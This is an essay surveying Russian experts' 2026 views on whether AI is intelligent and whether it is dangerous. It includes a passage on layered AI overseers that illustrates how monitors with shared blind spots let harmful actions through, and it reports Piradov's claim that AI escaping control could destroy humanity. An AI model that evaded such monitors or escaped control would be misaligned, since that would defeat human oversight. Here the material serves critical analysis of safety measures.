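Savelyev claims that true AI is impossible and that the threat from AI is a myth. A person can accept one claim and reject the other, and Russian scientists and public figures who spoke about AI in the press in 2026 held several combinations of views on the two claims.

Some of the disagreement is about what "artificial intelligence" means. Vitaly Sergeev, deputy head of the St Petersburg branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said in an interview, which the branch republished in January 2026, that some people use the term for any deep automation of production and others for machine learning or the processing of large data sets. He thinks this vagueness feeds both huge expectations and serious risks. It also means that someone who says AI doesn't exist and someone who fears it may be talking about different things.

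### Not intelligent, but harmful

Anatoly Wasserman, a deputy in the State Duma, sounds the most like Savelyev. In June 2026 he said that artificial intelligence does not yet exist and that there are only "imitators of intelligence", according to Vesti, which cited the news agency TASS. By saying "yet", he left room for real artificial intelligence later, which Savelyev rules out.

Wasserman nevertheless advises people not to use AI at all. He says experience shows that users seriously damage their intellect, and that checking what AI produces often takes more effort than doing the work oneself. Vyacheslav Dubynin, a physiologist at Moscow State University, gave a milder warning in October, telling RT that handing too many complex tasks to AI can, within a few weeks, reduce the brain's ability to cope with them.

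Some evidence supports this, at least among people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey practise mathematics with or without a chatbot. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it than pupils who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. So the harm depends on how people use AI, which supports using it carefully but not Wasserman's advice to avoid it. The experiment measured how well pupils learned something new, so it doesn't show whether adults lose skills they already have.

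Savelyev's theory gives him a reason to share this worry. If the brain is as lazy as he says and hard thinking improves it, a machine that does people's thinking should be very tempting and rather bad for them, whether or not the machine can think.

The historian Vardan Bagdasaryan goes further than Wasserman on both questions. In *Опасная метафора* (A Dangerous Metaphor), an interview that the newspaper Zavtra published in December 2026, he says that there is no artificial intelligence, only a metaphor that transfers a human quality to a technical system. He considers the metaphor itself harmful. He argues that people who believe machines have intellect start to expect the stronger machine intellect to displace the weaker human one, or conclude that humans should merge with machines to keep up. He prefers the term "generative information technologies".

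Renaming the systems wouldn't change what they do, but Savelyev is right that names are worth arguing about. In September, RT reported that President Trump had signed an order requiring US authorities to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Bagdasaryan's reasons for denying machine intelligence are very different from Savelyev's. Bagdasaryan relies partly on the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers had assumed without proof that the brain works like a computer, that the mind follows formal rules, and that rules can capture every human activity. Bagdasaryan says these assumptions have failed. But Dreyfus was criticising programs whose rules people wrote by hand. A modern neural network learns from examples, so it can translate well even if nobody can state the rules of good translation.

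Bagdasaryan's other reason is religious. He says that each person has a soul and that a machine cannot have one, so its products will always differ in principle from those of a human mind. No experiment could settle this. Savelyev reaches a similar conclusion, but he looks for the sources of thought in the brain's tissue, and the two men's premises can hardly both be right.

Bagdasaryan thinks the danger is that people become less human. He concedes that AI speeds up searches and can reduce routine work, but says that most people use it to avoid thinking, and gives the example of schoolchildren who ask it for the multiplication table. He also cites falling scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, as evidence of intellectual decline. Chatbots can't be the main cause of the fall, because average scores in wealthy countries had already dropped sharply in the 2022 round, which pupils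 took before ChatGPT came out. But he blames technology more broadly, so this only partly answers his argument.

### Capable, with and without alarm

Mikhail Piradov is a neurologist, a vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the director of a national centre for neurology and neuroscience. He thinks AI will destroy humanity if it escapes human control. He told a press conference on brain health that "we simply won't be needed by these algorithms" because they will think and solve problems faster than people, according to the Moskva news agency. He also doubts that people will remain more creative than AI.

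Piradov and Savelyev have both spent their careers studying the brain, yet they disagree completely about the danger of AI, so expertise on the brain doesn't lead to any particular view of AI. The standard that Sokolov applies to specialists who leave their field applies to Piradov too. Piradov's argument, as he gave it, is that people will be slower than machines or useless to them, but it doesn't explain how algorithms would gain power over people or why they would use it to kill them.

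Gennady Krasnikov, the Academy's president and a specialist in microelectronics, is calmer than Piradov but also expects control to become a problem. In August he told Vesti that AI's possibilities are huge and are changing how scientists do research. In September he told RIA Novosti that nobody can stop AI's development and that people will at some stage find AI harder to control. He said another AI should then control it, perhaps with a third AI for extra safety. He also wants rules for how developers build models, and close study of the weaknesses in the software frameworks behind them.

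How much safety this adds depends on whether the overseers make different mistakes. Suppose an AI system attempts 100 harmful actions and each overseer catches 90% of them. If the second overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it catches nine of the ten the first missed, and one gets through. If both learned from similar data and have the same blind spots, the second may catch none of the ten. Krasnikov's proposal is reasonable, but somebody would have to test the overseers together, and people would still have to judge the results.

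The mathematician Alexei Savvateev is also worried and has warned against an all-powerful AI. Tseplyaev's article about the warning also discusses the condition under which AI would be a useful tool for humanity, so Savvateev isn't rejecting the technology as such. Alexander Kononov, a futurologist at the Academy's Institute for Systems Analysis, told RT in September that people should look for ways to make AI safer instead of holding it back.

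Alexander Kugaevskikh, the ITMO specialist who says that neural networks have little in common with brains, is the clearest case of someone who rates AI's abilities highly and isn't afraid of losing control of it. He told RT that the technology can already be called "general" or "strong" AI, and that the next stage is a superintelligence that will surpass humans. He says AI can't set its own goals because it lacks self-awareness. The phrase "too early to fear superintelligence" comes from a RuNews24 headline published the day after the RT interview and doesn't appear in the interview itself.

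Savelyev told RT in December that the fear of losing control is unfounded, even for AI whose decisions are too complex for people to follow. He considers AI a problem-solving tool and says it would have no goals of its own even if it improved itself. He also suspects that developers who ask for a slowdown want laws that few competitors could comply with. That may be true of some of them, but a self-interested warning can still be correct. Nor would this motive explain Piradov's warning, since he runs a neurology centre and doesn't compete with AI laboratories.

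Kugaevskikh made a better argument for worry in his September interview than Piradov did. He said that the more decisions people hand over to models, the less they will understand how the whole system works, until they lose the skills needed to take over in a crisis. He doesn't call this losing control, since the AI hasn't rebelled, but people who can't take over from a machine in an emergency have lost the most important kind of control over it.

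This also weakens a reassurance from Sergei Dudakov, a mathematician at Tver State University. He said in October that an AI runs on an ordinary, very powerful computer, so preventing a "machine uprising" only requires pulling the plug, Vesti reported. He does see risks in faulty software design and in AI methods that rest on guesswork. But pulling the plug works only if somebody notices the problem first and can manage without the machine. Australia's government learned of the June breach of its Medicare portal only in September. The breach is also hard to reconcile with the cybersecurity expert Alexander Dvoryansky's claim that same month that AI is fully under human control and has the principle of not harming people built into it, as Lenta.ru reported.

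| Speaker | Is AI intelligent? | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Savelyev | No, and true AI is impossible | No, the threat is a myth |
| Wasserman | Not yet, it only imitates intelligence | Yes, it weakens its users' minds |
| Bagdasaryan | No, and it can't be | Yes, it makes people less human |
| Kugaevskikh | It has reached "strong AI", but has no self-awareness | Not by escaping control, but people may delegate too much |
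| Dudakov | Its hardware is an ordinary computer | Not through an uprising, but through errors |
| Krasnikov | Its possibilities are huge | Yes, people will find it harder to control |
| Piradov | It will think faster than people | Yes, it could destroy humanity |

Savelyev is the only one of the seven who dismisses the danger without naming another risk. Journalists chose whom to quote, so the table can't show how common each view is in Russia. But some of the people in it share his doubts about machine intelligence and still find AI harmful, so Savelyev needs a separate argument that it isn't.

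### Doubts in academic journals

Scepticism about machine intelligence is also respectable in Russian academic philosophy. In *Российское образование на пути к искусственному интеллекту* (Russian Education on the Way to Artificial Intelligence, *Philosophy of Education*, 2025), Boris Mayer of Novosibirsk State Pedagogical University argues that intelligence has no agreed definition, so "artificial intelligence" has none either. In his view, the field has hidden this problem since Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. Mayer calls this a revival of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimuli and responses and ignored what happens in between.

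Like Savelyev, Mayer bases his argument on the brain, but he counts parts instead of describing living tissue. He says ChatGPT has about 175 billion adjustable parameters. A brain has about 150 trillion synapses, and he says each has about a thousand molecular switches, which makes the brain roughly a million times more complex.

Most of that gap comes from the choice of unit. Most parameters are connection weights, so the natural comparison is with a synapse, though a synapse is more complicated than a single number. If only synapses are counted, the ratio falls from about 860,000 to about 860. The figure of 175 billion parameters is for GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model with about a trillion parameters, which brings the ratio down to about 150. Engineers can narrow the gap by building larger models, so it doesn't prove impossibility.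 Savelyev's argument is stronger here, because he says that computers lack the right kind of parts, a problem that adding more of the existing parts wouldn't fix.

Mayer makes another argument that Savelyev doesn't, which is that people carry a changing model of their surroundings and use it to predict events and their own behaviour, whereas a network's apparent intelligence is an illusion because its developers supply the model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues found a counterexample in a very simple setting, the board game Othello. They trained a small network on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The network formed its own internal record of which squares were occupied and by whom, and when the researchers altered that record, the moves it predicted changed accordingly.

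Mayer mainly fears that officials who don't understand AI's limits will use it in schools to preserve the existing ways of managing schools. He quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot in 1966 and later argued that people shouldn't give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. Unlike Savelyev, Weizenbaum distinguished between whether a computer can do a task and whether giving it that task would cause harm.

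Oleg Gabrielyan, of Crimean Federal University, uses the word "impossible" more carefully. In *К вопросу о принципиальной (не)возможности сильного искусственного интеллекта* (On the Fundamental (Im)possibility of Strong Artificial Intelligence, 2024), he treats narrow AI as a solved problem and versatile general AI as achievable. He reserves "strong AI" for AI identical to human intelligence and even consciousness, which is close to Savelyev's "true AI". He thinks strong AI is impossible within the present scientific paradigm but might become possible if scientists reformulate the problem.

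Gabrielyan's reason is that human thinking starts from needs. Needs create motives, motives lead to goals, and in pursuing those goals a person finds meaning and understands things. He doubts that anyone can reproduce this whole chain artificially. He also answers engineers who say that AI need not resemble a brain any more than an aeroplane resembles a bird. He quotes a reply that designers built the aeroplane for a definite purpose, and asks what the purpose of AI is. Many systems have an obvious purpose, such as translating a text or finding a drug, but it is much harder to say what a machine with a human consciousness would be for.

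Gabrielyan's argument improves on Savelyev's because he defines what he thinks is impossible and admits that computers can do a great deal without it. He also criticises Dreyfus for refusing to change his position after computers beat people at chess. But Gabrielyan's position is hard to refute too, since he could describe any future success as the arrival of a new paradigm.

### Is there evidence of his influence?

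These similarities do not show that anyone got their ideas from Savelyev. Dreyfus published his first attack on AI in 1965, when Savelyev was a child, and the writers who name their sources cite people other than Savelyev. Bagdasaryan credits Dreyfus. Mayer relies heavily on Weizenbaum and takes his count of the brain's switches from a 2022 talk by Sergey Kabanikhin, a corresponding member of the Academy. Gabrielyan discusses Dreyfus and two other well-known Western critics, John Searle and Roger Penrose.

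Bagdasaryan recalls that Soviet critics under Stalin rejected the comparison that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, drew between the human mind and a complex machine. He denies that the authorities persecuted cybernetics, but this is too generous to them. A Soviet philosophical dictionary of 1954 called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience, although the state was building computers at the time. He is right, though, that the objection is old, and Russian readers could have met it long before Savelyev's books.

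A search for Savelyev's name in one collection of news returned ten articles from July to November 2026, but his name did not appear in the headline or displayed text of any of them. The top result was RT's interview with Kugaevskikh about networks and brains. The search did not cover journals, citation indexes or video, where most of his audience is, so it doesn't show that he is absent from the debate.

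Better evidence would be a citation, or a speaker who repeats his argument and credits him. His unusual numbers could also help trace his influence. Anyone might say that a computer isn't a brain, but someone who argues against AI by claiming that each neuron has up to 1,300 glial cells, or that a hard-working brain uses 38% of the body's oxygen, has quite possibly read Savelyev.
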